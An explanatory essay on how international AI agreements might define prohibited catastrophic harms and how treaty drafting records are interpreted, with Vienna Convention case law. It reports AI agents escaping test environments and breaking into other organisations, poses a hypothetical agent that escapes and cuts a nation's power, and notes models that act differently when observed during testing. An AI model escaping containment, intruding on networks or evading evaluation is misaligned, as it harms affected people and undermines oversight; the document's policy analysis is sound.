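# Defining prohibited catastrophic harms in international AI agreements, and the use of drafting records to interpret them

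## Treaties, drafting records and the state of AI diplomacy

A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law, and a multilateral treaty is one with three or more parties. States have used multilateral treaties to ban biological and chemical weapons, make genocide a crime and restrict nuclear tests. In recent years governments, researchers and some heads of AI companies have asked for international rules against the gravest dangers of artificial intelligence. Negotiators of such a treaty would have to define what it forbids while the technology was still changing. Years later, other people, in foreign ministries and perhaps in courts, would have to decide which events the definition covers. They would begin with the text and, if it left them in doubt, might turn to the drafting records.

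### How states make a treaty

Treaty negotiations begin when governments give negotiators a mandate to work on a stated subject, through a resolution of the UN General Assembly or a decision in some other body. States that want a narrow treaty push for a narrow mandate, so the argument about scope often starts before anybody has drafted an article. The first draft comes from the chair of the talks, a group of like-minded states, or a standing body of experts such as the International Law Commission, whose members the General Assembly elects. Delegations reply with amendments, and the chair puts the disputed words in square brackets. Halfway through the talks, a single sentence can contain several alternative verbs, and much of the negotiation consists of settling the disputed wording so that the brackets can be removed.

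At large conferences, a main committee open to every delegation debates the substance, while a smaller drafting committee tidies the wording and checks that the different language versions match. Much of the bargaining takes place in corridors and in closed "informals", where nobody keeps official minutes.

The delegations then adopt the text, either by consensus, meaning that no delegation objects, or by a vote, which at a conference usually requires a two-thirds majority. Consensus gives every delegation something close to a veto, so delegations often agree on vaguer wording to avoid an objection. Adoption settles the wording but does not bind any state. A state signs to show that it intends to join, and ratifies, often after its parliament has approved, to accept the obligations. The treaty enters into force when enough states have ratified it. When signing or ratifying, a state may attach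 a reservation, which excludes or alters a provision for that state, or a declaration of how it understands a term.

| Stage | Papers it usually leaves | What a later reader can learn from them |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Resolution, debate on the resolution, background studies | Which subjects the negotiators had authority to cover |
| First draft | Draft articles, sometimes with a commentary | What the first authors meant by a term |
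| Negotiation | Written amendments, working papers, successive bracketed drafts | Which wordings the delegations considered and dropped |
| Committees | Committee reports, summary records of meetings | Why a wording changed, if anybody gave a reason |
| Adoption | Final text, record of votes, explanations of vote, agreed understandings | Who accepted the wording, and on what reading |
| Signature and ratification | Reservations, declarations, papers for national parliaments | How one state reads the text on its own account |

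A treaty's drafting record is the set of documents that negotiators produce while working on it: drafts, proposals, votes, meeting records and committee reports. Lawyers call it preparatory work or *travaux préparatoires*. It generally excludes national papers from the ratification stage because they come too late. The quality of these records varies widely. Some conferences left volumes of printed minutes detailed enough to trace the debate over a single word, while others left little more than drafts with no explanation of the changes.

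### One phrase, two readings

Suppose forty states conclude a treaty requiring each to prohibit AI systems that cause "catastrophic harm". Three years later, a company in Arden, a member state, is testing an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. The agent escapes its test environment and enters the control network of the electricity grid in Belmar, another member state. Large parts of Belmar lose power for six days. Thirty-one people die, most of them in hospitals and care homes, and the losses come to about $9 billion.

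Belmar's government calls this catastrophic harm and accuses Arden of breaking the treaty. Arden's government answers that a catastrophe means deaths in the thousands, and that Belmar's ageing switchgear, not the agent, caused most of the outage. The treaty's wording is consistent with both governments' readings.

The two governments might then turn to the drafting record. If the committee replaced "mass casualties" in an early draft with "catastrophic harm" because several delegations wanted to cover attacks on power and water, Belmar's case is much stronger. But the record may show only that somebody proposed adding "prolonged failure of critical infrastructure" and that the committee left it out, with no reason in the minutes. Arden will then argue that the delegates rejected the idea, and Belmar that they thought it too obvious to state. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties,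 which sets the general rules for interpreting treaties, governs how far either government may rely on such records.

### What people mean by catastrophic AI harm

Three kinds of event recur in the diplomatic texts. The first is mass killing with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon built or obtained with the help of AI. The usual worry is that a model could supply scarce expertise. The second is a cyberattack large enough to disable services a population depends on, such as electricity, water, hospitals or payments. The third is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the will of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it. All three appear in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026, whose signatories, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), want evaluations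 of advanced models to give them particular attention.

The borderline items on the list are less settled. Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, named AI-assisted biological weapons, cyberattacks by AI agents and the lethal use of autonomous systems as his three worries, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists military use and mass surveillance among the possible flashpoints between the United States and China.

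The kinds of harm also overlap in practice. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software and models. Anthropic and Meta revealed that some of their models had also broken into other organisations during tests, The Straits Times reported in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Each incident was a cyber intrusion and, at least for a time, a failure of control. A treaty with one article on cyberattacks and another on loss of control would have to provide for an event that falls under both, or under neither if the cyberattack article covers only attacks that a person ordered.

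### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no binding treaty deals specifically with catastrophic AI harm. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a binding treaty, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The UN talks on autonomous weapons, which grew out of a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, have not yet produced a treaty and recently suffered a setback. Only political statements and one bilateral arrangement address the gravest harms, and nearly all of these date from the last four months.

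The bilateral arrangement came out of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington on September 23 to 25. A few days earlier, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng had met for about eight hours in New York, and their discussions included a way to notify each other of AI incidents. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and on a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

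Each government announced this in its own document, and the two documents use different terms for the technology. The White House fact sheet, quoted by The Korea Times in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses "SI" for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and records that the leaders agreed to use it. The Chinese foreign ministry wrote "AI", according to The Straits Times. The difference could matter because researchers have long used "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability. A government that wanted to keep quiet about an accident with an ordinary model could argue that no "SI incident" had occurred. Anyone settling that dispute would have to work from two unilateral announcements, with no published common text.

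The term "incident" is no clearer. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether it covers a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion piece from India, compares the channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. It argues that the hotline worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like, whereas there is no shared definition of an AI incident. This somewhat overstates how clear nuclear incidents were, since the Cold War had false alarms, but AI incidents do lack a shared definition. Bessent has said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings of serious incidents involving its models. EconoTimes pointed out in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds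 Remain Unclear* (2026) that public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

In mid-November the mechanism was still not working, and the two governments relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to Reuters reporting in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). After meeting Xi again in Shenzhen that month, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI without giving details, KJZZ reported in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

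### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Other governments have taken a multilateral route. On September 21, 2026, Stubb and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) at UN headquarters in New York. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones of their day. Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch: the president of the European Commission, the president and prime minister of Finland, and one leader each from Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea did not sign.

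The signatories make three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and see that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
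- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore an international institution that can set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The Call is not binding, and the leaders left the thresholds for later negotiation, as Hindustan Times observed in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Some of the vagueness was deliberate. According to InfoCom, Stubb would personally like a body comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but he left the form open to avoid putting off governments wary of the UN. The organisers also decided against asking for a slowdown or a pause. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) shows that on the day of the launch the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged member states to explore an institution in almost the same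 words as the Call, including the phrase "capability thresholds". If a mandate for treaty talks follows, its drafters may well start from that phrase, and the Call would then be one of the first documents people consulted to find out what it meant.

The Paris Call followed on November 9, at a meeting convened by French President Emmanuel Macron. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it with ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Global News also listed Japan as an endorser in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* The developers promised to disclose known risks, give qualified outside evaluators access and have ways to shut down their systems. Governments undertook to clarify who is liable "in case of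 large-scale damages", including across borders. Neither article gives a threshold for "large-scale". Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to the contents but that "it will never work" without regulators to follow up.

### Whether a treaty is likely, and why the wording matters anyway

Many observers expect no treaty soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The American position supports his view. In the week of the Call, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). After the summit with Xi, Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump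 and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation helped negotiate the Global Digital Compact, a UN framework on digital cooperation. In an interview with the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg, Dwan recalled that some reluctance also came from developing countries' suspicion that talk of AI safety was a way to deny them the technology, which was similar to how they saw nuclear non-proliferation. Dwan now sees more agreement that safety needs discussion.

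Some people think a treaty is the wrong thing to work on. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the talks between the two countries to remain a modest exchange of technical practice, with no negotiation. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, objected to the Call because a worldwide agreement takes years, while governments could enforce existing European law and hacking statutes against AI companies now (cash.ch, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). He is right that a treaty normally takes years, but governments can enforce existing law while they draft one.

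The main reply to the pessimists is that their forecast is right for ordinary times but not necessarily for a crisis. Rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically possible only in a crisis, according to Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026). In a crisis, governments turn to proposals that already exist. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, for example, states took only five months to adopt a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, on September 26, which is very fast for a multilateral treaty. It helped that negotiators could build on non-binding guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published on the same subject in 1985.

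One case proves little, and in 1986 states already had an agency with a staff and a meeting room. But the case suggests that states have to work on definitions before a disaster, since a conference responding to one has little time for it. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, similarly argue for regular, narrow talks between Washington and Beijing before an emergency requires them. The Tribune urges India to help define "incident" and "capability threshold" now, before the two powers settle the definitions between themselves.

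## How a treaty's words and drafting record will be read

Whoever defines "catastrophic harm" or "incident", the people who apply the definition years later will interpret it under Articles 31 to 33 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which has been in force since January 1980 and has 119 parties. China is a party, but the United States signed and never ratified. This makes little difference for interpretation, because the three articles also count as customary law, which binds states outside the convention and applies to treaties older than it. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, restated this in May 2026 in *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87*, an advisory opinion on a labour treaty from 1948.

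A drafter who knows the method can predict, but only roughly, which words will decide a dispute and which documents a reader is free to ignore. Gupta (2026) recalls in *Can the ILO Interpret Differently?* that Sir Humphrey Waldock, who steered the drafting of these rules, called treaty interpretation partly an art.

### The general rule, step by step

Article 31 begins by requiring a reader to interpret a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The judges in The Hague treat this as a single operation, but the parts are easier to understand one at a time. The imaginary blackout in Belmar can serve as a test case.

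The ordinary meaning of "catastrophic" includes no number, so Arden and Belmar cannot use it to determine whether 31 deaths are enough. "Harm" is more useful to Belmar because it is broad enough to include a power cut, and courts can read broad nouns broadly. Convention 87, a 1948 labour treaty, protects the right of unions to organise their "activities". The International Court of Justice read that word as generally covering any action in pursuit of an objective, which could include a strike.

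Context means the rest of the treaty, including its preamble and annexes. It also includes any agreement that all the parties made in connection with concluding the treaty, and any instrument that some of them made and the others accepted as related to it. An agreed understanding, in which the negotiators jointly record what a term means, can qualify. Suppose the forty states had adopted, alongside the treaty, a joint statement that "catastrophic harm" includes a long failure of the electricity supply. Belmar could then rely on it under Article 31. If the same sentence appeared only in a committee's minutes, it would belong to the drafting record and rank lower, so negotiators may gain more by moving it into a joint statement than by improving its wording.

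Readers usually look to the preamble for a treaty's object and purpose. A preamble that mentions only threats to human survival would help Arden's case, and one that mentions essential services would help Belmar's. Delegates who neglect the preamble's wording therefore lose an argument they could have used later.

Readers must also take account of material outside the text, including any later agreement between the parties about what the treaty means and any subsequent practice that establishes such an agreement. Agreement is hard to establish through practice, as the 2026 opinion showed. A significant majority of the parties to Convention 87 had accepted that it protected strikes, but the judges found that objections from a number of states ruled out an agreement. They therefore treated the majority's practice only as a lesser aid to interpretation. In an AI treaty, objections from a few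 determined states could likewise prevent practice from establishing an agreement.

The remaining item is other international law that applies between the parties. The judges used the two 1966 UN human rights covenants in this way, although some parties to Convention 87 had not joined them. Only eight were outside one covenant and seven outside the other, and the judges found no sign that these states disagreed. By the same reasoning, a phrase such as "biological weapon" in an AI treaty would probably be interpreted using the Biological Weapons Convention, which nearly every state has joined. The Council of Europe's AI convention has far fewer parties, so it would be much harder to use in this way.

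Finally, a term has a special meaning under Article 31 if whoever claims that meaning proves that the parties intended it. If a treaty used Trump's term "super intelligence" and one government maintained that the parties meant AI in general, the obvious place for that government to look for proof would be the drafting record. Interpreters can therefore reach the record through Article 31 itself.

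Article 33 covers treaties in several languages. Each authentic version has equal authority unless the treaty provides otherwise, and readers presume that a term means the same in all of them. If the versions differ in a way that the other rules cannot remove, readers choose the meaning that best reconciles them, taking into account the treaty's object and purpose. UN treaties normally have six authentic versions. In an AI treaty, the word "safety" could cause such a difference, because Chinese *anquan*, Russian *bezopasnost* and Spanish *seguridad* can each mean both "safety" and "security", which English keeps apart. A duty to report "safety failures" would arguably include the theft of a model in the Chinese version but arguably not in the English one.

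### The two uses of the drafting record

Only Article 32 names the drafting record, listing it among the "supplementary means of interpretation". A reader must follow the steps in Article 31 but "may" consult the record. Article 32 gives the record two uses.

A reader may always consult the record to confirm a meaning that Article 31 has already produced. A reader may use it to determine the meaning only if the text is still ambiguous or unclear after the steps in Article 31, or if those steps give a plainly absurd or unreasonable result. Belmar and Arden could easily meet that condition, since "catastrophic harm" is ambiguous on any view. It would be harder to meet if the treaty had defined the term as "the death of 1,000 or more persons". Belmar might produce minutes in which every speaker assumed that long blackouts counted, but it would first have to explain how the numerical definition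 was ambiguous.

The article's list of supplementary means is open-ended. In its 2026 opinion, the International Court of Justice considered several other things alongside the drafting record, including practice followed by a majority of the parties but not all, and the views of the bodies that supervise the labour treaty. It said it could give those views "great weight". An AI treaty with an expert committee could be read the same way, and the committee's later reports might then count for more than anything the negotiators said.

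### Why the record came second

The wording of Article 32 comes almost unchanged from the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), published with a commentary. According to Etinski, in *Means of Interpretation and Their Interrelationship*, the Commission's members agreed on which materials a reader could use but disagreed on their order of priority. Some lawyers of the time thought a reader should look for what the parties had really intended, which would have made the drafting record among the best evidence. Others thought a reader should start from the text.

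The Commission gave priority to the text, presuming that it expressed the parties' intentions. The commentary ranks the drafting record lower partly because a draft or a speech shows what some delegation wanted before anyone had agreed to anything. By contrast, when all the parties later agree on a meaning, or act in a way that shows agreement, they have the same authority as when they made the treaty. The Commission also distrusted negotiating records, which it said were often incomplete or misleading.

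The Commission therefore offered the record as an aid to an interpretation that the general rule still governs. Dörr and Schmalenbach (2012), in the standard commentary *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, likewise explain that the label "supplementary" is meant to stop readers from treating preparatory work as a separate method. The Commission's worry about the quality of the record applies at least as much to AI talks, where closed informal meetings and separate announcements leave little record.

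### Can the record overrule a clear text?

Scholars disagree about how low this ranks the drafting record. On the restrictive view, Article 31 is the general rule and Article 32 only supplements it, so the record can determine a meaning only after the general rule has failed. Where the general rule has succeeded, the record can only confirm the result. A record that contradicts a clear text does not confirm it, so the reader must follow the text. Georges Abi-Saab, a former member of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, described a "rigid sequence" in which a reader exhausts each step before moving to the next.

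Mortenson's *The Travaux of Travaux* (2013) disputes the history behind this view, using the minutes, internal memoranda and rejected amendments of the bodies that prepared the Vienna Convention, some of them unpublished. The Vienna conference rejected an American proposal to let readers weigh all the circumstances together, which supporters of the restrictive view can cite as evidence. Mortenson argues that the delegates rejected it because they associated it with the American scholar Myres McDougal, whose method they thought would let interpreters replace the text with good public policy, and not because they objected to drafting records as such. When a few delegates tried to limit the use of drafting records to ambiguous or absurd texts, the others refused every time. The delegates also relied heavily on drafting records whenever they argued about an existing treaty.

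They also discussed the problems with such records, including which documents belong in them, how a negotiator might plant a self-serving statement, and how some governments have better access to them than others. According to Mortenson, they expected a reader to form a provisional view of the text and then, in any seriously contested case, routinely check that view against the record.

Using a drafting record to prove that drafting records matter is somewhat circular. Mortenson answers that even the strictest reader may consult the record when a text is ambiguous, and that scholars' long argument over Articles 31 and 32 suggests those articles are ambiguous. This seems fair. Mortenson leaves open whether decades of contrary practice have overridden what the delegates meant, which is the harder problem for a drafter today.

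Stephen Schwebel focused on the word "confirm". While a judge in The Hague, he asked in the title of Schwebel (1997), *May Preparatory Work be Used to Correct Rather than Confirm*, whether the record may also correct a text that seems clear. Mortenson reports that Schwebel thought the apparent hierarchy between the two articles "unreal". The restrictive view does have an odd consequence. Under it, a reader may always check whether the record supports the text, but must ignore the record if it does not.

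Schwebel had faced this problem in a case between Qatar and Bahrain. A draft agreement had allowed "either of the two parties" to take their territorial dispute to the International Court of Justice after a certain date. Bahrain insisted on changing this wording, and the minutes that the two governments signed at Doha in 1990 said "the parties" could do so. Qatar then filed alone. In 1995 the majority held that the final text allowed one state to file by itself, and did not accept that the change in wording proved Bahrain's reading. Schwebel dissented because he thought the change showed that Bahrain had refused to let either state file alone.

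In practice, judges are less strict than the restrictive view. Jan Klabbers, whom Mortenson quotes, could not think of a serious lawyer who would not at least look at the preparatory work. That is only an impression, but a count of citations would be hard to interpret. Kenneth Vandevelde, whom Mortenson also quotes, suspects that courts read the record whether or not the text looks clear. If the record agrees with their first reading, they call the text clear and cite the record as confirmation. If it disagrees, they can call the text ambiguous and cite the record as decisive. Counting how often courts use the record to confirm a meaning and how often to determine one would then show only which label judges chose after reading it.

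Mortenson is persuasive about what the delegates of 1969 thought, but the restrictive view is the better guide to how international judges will write their judgments. Drafters can expect judges to read the record and to follow the text if the two conflict.

### "National origin" in Qatar v. United Arab Emirates

The Court's 2021 judgment in Qatar v. United Arab Emirates shows how this method applies to a disputed definition. In June 2017 the UAE broke off relations with Qatar. It ordered Qatari residents and visitors to leave within 14 days, barred Qataris from entering, and closed its borders, ports and airspace to them (Bhandari, 2021, *Dissenting opinion of Judge Bhandari*). Qatar sued under the 1965 convention against racial discrimination, which covers distinctions based on race, colour, descent, or national or ethnic origin. The UAE replied that it had acted on people's current nationality,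 not their national origin. If "national origin" did not include current nationality, the Court could not hear the complaint about the expulsions.

In *Application of the CERD* (2021), the International Court of Justice held that "national origin" in the convention does not include current nationality. The judges began with the words. "Origin" suggested a bond that a person has at birth, while a state grants nationality and a person can change it. Race, colour and descent, the other items in the list, are also present at birth. For context, the judges read the next two paragraphs of the same article, which exclude distinctions between citizens and non-citizens from the convention and leave nationality law alone, provided that it does not discriminate against a particular nationality. They inferred from the preamble, written during decolonisation, that the convention aimed to end hierarchies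 based on inherent characteristics. Most parties' own laws treat people differently by nationality, and the judges did not believe that the convention was meant to cover all such treatment. Both governments had also argued from the convention's different language versions, but the judges reached their answer without comparing them.

They acknowledged that they no longer needed the drafting record, but they examined it because both governments had argued from it in detail. Three UN bodies had worked on the definition in turn. In the first, several members remarked that every country distinguishes its nationals from foreigners. The second produced a draft with a sentence in square brackets stating that "national origin" did not cover a person's status as a citizen. In the third, France and the United States proposed stating that the term "does not mean 'nationality' or 'citizenship'". They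 later withdrew this proposal in favour of a compromise from nine other states, which became the two paragraphs on citizens and nationality law.

Qatar argued that nationality was included because the delegates had considered and not adopted a sentence excluding it. The International Court of Justice answered that France and the United States had withdrawn that sentence because the compromise met their concerns, so the record as a whole confirmed the narrow reading, which excluded nationality. The Court upheld the UAE's objection and found that it had no jurisdiction. The vote was eleven to six, according to Keane (2021) in *Application of the International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms*.

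Judge Dalveer Bhandari drew the opposite conclusion from the same documents. He reasoned that the delegates had rejected a general exclusion of nationality and adopted limited exceptions instead, so anything the exceptions did not cover remained forbidden. He also doubted the contrast between birth and nationality, because nearly everyone in Qatar acquires nationality by descent.

The majority had the better explanation of the withdrawal. France and the United States had called the compromise "entirely acceptable", which they were unlikely to say if they thought they had lost the point. But Bhandari identified a gap. The compromise clearly lets a state treat foreigners differently from its own citizens, but it is much less clear whether a state may single out one group of foreigners, as the UAE had done. The delegates of 1965 had a proposed sentence that would have settled the question, but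 they gave it up in the compromise, and 17 judges divided over the question 56 years later.

### The right to strike

The 2026 opinion addressed whether Convention 87 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency in which governments, employers and workers all have seats, protects the right to strike. The convention protects freedom of association. It has 158 ratifications and never mentions strikes, as the Los Angeles Times' *United Nations' top court says right to strike is protected* (2026) noted. ILO committees had nonetheless come to read a right to strike into it, which employers' representatives had challenged since 1989. In 2012 the dispute stopped one committee from examining any cases of non-compliance, and in November 2023 the ILO's Governing Body asked the Court to settle it. In a non-binding opinion, the judges advised by ten votes to four that the convention protects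 the right to strike.

Some participants wanted the drafting record to carry extra weight because ILO records document bargaining among governments, employers and workers. The International Court of Justice gave the record only its ordinary role under Article 32. It also held that a missing term shows that the parties deliberately left something out only if the treaty's text, context and purpose support that conclusion. Because strikes are one of the main tools unions use to defend their members, the judges thought the treaty's purpose favoured protecting strikes.

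They then examined the record. An American union federation had proposed asking how far the right to strike was recognised, but the UN resolution that set the drafting in motion did not mention strikes. The ILO's secretariat later asked governments a narrower question, whether the treaty should state that public officials' right to associate did not prejudge their right to strike. Most governments that replied said yes. The Netherlands and Norway wanted to keep strikes out of the treaty altogether. In its 1948 report, the secretariat wrote that several governments had stressed, "justifiably it would appear", that the planned convention dealt with freedom of association and not with the right to strike. It left the provision out of the draft.

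The court found this evidence "inconclusive" because nearly all the replies concerned public officials rather than strikes in general. Judge Peter Tomka, one of four dissenters, thought the record left little doubt that nobody had intended to include a right to strike. Vice-President Julia Sebutinde, in the majority, thought the text was clear enough without the record. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Workers of the World, Unite… and Strike?* (2026), Julia Emtseva describes the split and warns that other courts now have a model for reaching a result from the text and then declaring an inconvenient record inconclusive. Pradhan (2026), in *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, supports the outcome but wanted the reasoning to pay more attention to what states had consented to.

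Tomka has a good case on the drafting record alone, because its clearest general statement goes against the right to strike. But that statement is weak evidence, because it is a secretariat's interpretation of answers to a different question. Whether or not Tomka is right, negotiators who want to keep something out of a broad prohibition in an AI treaty, such as military systems or ordinary product failures, should write the exclusion into the text rather than leave the subject unmentioned and rely on the minutes to explain why.

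### What a rejected proposal proves

Deleting a proposed phrase from a draft treaty proves that the delegates knew of the idea. It rarely proves by itself that they adopted the opposite, though lawyers are fond of deleted text because it looks like a decision. Delegates drop a phrase because they oppose it, because they think other words already cover it, because it falls outside their mandate, or because somebody conceded it in exchange for something unrelated.

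The defeat of the American proposal at the Vienna conference is a warning that later readers can misunderstand a vote. If Mortenson is right, readers believed for decades that the delegates were passing judgment on drafting records, when they were rejecting a theory of interpretation.

Sometimes the inference is sound. The ILO's request to the Court originally had a second question, about whether one of its expert committees had the authority to find a right to strike in the convention. The Governing Body took that question out before voting. The International Court of Justice accordingly declined to answer it, on the ground that to bring back something the Governing Body had deliberately left out would put the Court's judgment in place of the Governing Body's. This was an easy case. The deleted question stood by itself, nothing replaced it, and the same body both removed it and adopted the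 final text. (Tomka complained that the Court had answered it all the same, by giving the committees' views "great weight".)

In the blackout dispute, a phrase about "prolonged failure of critical infrastructure" appeared in one draft but not the next. How the governments could fairly interpret the omission depends on what else the drafting papers contain.

| What the papers contain | Fair inference | Inference that goes too far |
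|---|---|---|
| Two drafts, with and without the phrase, and no explanation | The delegates knew of the idea | They opposed it |
| Several delegates call the phrase unnecessary because "harm" already covers it, and nobody disagrees | The treaty covers long blackouts, which helps Belmar | It covers every power cut |
| Speeches against covering infrastructure, then a vote to delete | Damage to infrastructure is not enough by itself, which helps Arden | Deaths that result from a blackout do not count either |
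| The sponsor withdraws the phrase after the committee adds "serious disruption of essential services" | The new wording meets the sponsor's concern, as far as its words reach | The delegates rejected the sponsor's aim |
| The chair drops the phrase as part of a package deal | Some delegations would not accept the package with it | Any particular reading of the words that remain |

A single sentence of explanation in a committee report can move a deletion from the top row to one of the others.

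### When the readers are governments

Most arms control disputes never reach a court. The International Court of Justice can decide a case only if the states involved have consented, and they seldom do where weapons are concerned. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a government that suspects a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where five states have a veto. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows referral to the Court only if both sides agree. In 2014 the Marshall Islands sued nine nuclear-armed states over their duty to negotiate disarmament. Only three of the cases went forward, and in 2016 the Court dismissed all three without deciding what the duty requires.

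An AI treaty that affected military systems or the leading companies' most valuable models would probably follow that pattern. Its main readers would be legal advisers in foreign ministries and the staff of whatever body the treaty creates. They know the Vienna Convention and argue in its terms, but nobody makes them follow its steps in order. An adviser whose minister wants a particular answer can start with the drafting record and work back to the text. There is also no neutral reader to declare the record inconclusive. Each ministry has its own notes of the closed meetings, so governments may be arguing from different records, and states that join late may have no notes.

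Joint documents are more valuable when no court has the last word on what a treaty means. An agreed understanding, or a later decision by all the parties on what a term means, makes it harder to read the minutes selectively. Later practice may also settle some points, but a government that disagrees can keep objecting.

Some judges may still have to interpret the treaty. Arden would need a national law against dangerous AI systems to meet its obligations, and that law would probably copy the treaty's phrase "catastrophic harm". If Arden's prosecutors then charged the company over the blackout, the company's lawyers would have strong reason to consult the minutes.

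## Choosing what to ban: outcomes, capabilities, behaviour or computing power

Arden and Belmar are arguing over the word "catastrophic" because their treaty bans a result. If it had banned agents that can break into other people's networks, the number of deaths would not matter. A treaty can prohibit a harmful outcome, a capability (what a system is able to do), a behaviour (what a system does), or a human activity, such as a line of research or a particular use. It can also prohibit crossing a proxy threshold, which is a limit on a measurable quantity that stands in for a danger nobody can measure directly. The choice determines when a breach happens, who commits it and what evidence would prove it.

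Researchers have published draft treaties and lists of "red lines" (uses, behaviours or capabilities that an agreement would forbid outright). No government wrote any of them, but a conference could start from their wording.

### Harmful outcomes

Almost none of these proposals bans only an outcome. The closest is the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Chinese and Western scientists agreed in Beijing at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). One of its five red lines prohibits AI able to carry out cyberattacks by itself "resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". This is still partly a ban on a capability. One government could read it as forbidding any system able to cause such losses, while another could read it as applying only once the losses have occurred.

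With an outcome ban, drafters do not need to foresee how the harm will come about. A ban on long blackouts would cover one caused by a kind of AI that nobody had imagined when the delegates adopted the text. But nobody can breach the ban until the harm has happened, so an AI agent that enters a grid's control network and does no damage breaks no rule. For the very worst harms, this delay defeats the purpose, since nobody could enforce a ban on human extinction after the event. The accuser also has to prove causation, which is why Arden keeps bringing up Belmar's old switchgear. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that outcome bans depend on incident reporting and liability. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no duty of their own to report serious AI incidents.

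### Capabilities

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as an AI so far beyond human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". It is a full draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. Most of IDAIS's red lines also concern capabilities. For example, no system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance".

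A capability ban applies as soon as somebody builds a system with the banned capability, so governments can act before the system hurts anyone. The ban does not cover harm from a weaker system used for a task it cannot do reliably, such as running a water supply.

Testers would show a violation by setting the model tasks and seeing what it can do. MIRI's definition is almost impossible to test this way, because only the disaster itself would be conclusive. Testers would have to infer the ability from performance on lesser tasks, and whether a system "could" succeed also depends on how well people have defended themselves. In practice, Scher and colleagues rely mostly on other provisions, including a presumption that unauthorised training above their limits aims at superintelligence.

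Narrower capabilities are easier to test, but the results are hard to interpret. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, cite the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that cannot answer hard biology questions is probably no use to somebody trying to make a bioweapon, but a model that can answer them may still be unable to guide a beginner through the work. Righetti suggests tests that would give policymakers a clear answer, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. Regulators rarely ask for such tests. In 136 provisions on evaluation, Schwab and colleagues found only two mentions of human uplift testing, which measures what a model adds to a person's own abilities.

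The model's behaviour may also mislead the testers. In December 2025, 76 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society discussed red lines in London at the Athens Roundtable, an annual meeting on AI and law. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, participants noted that advanced models have already acted differently when they detected that they were being observed.

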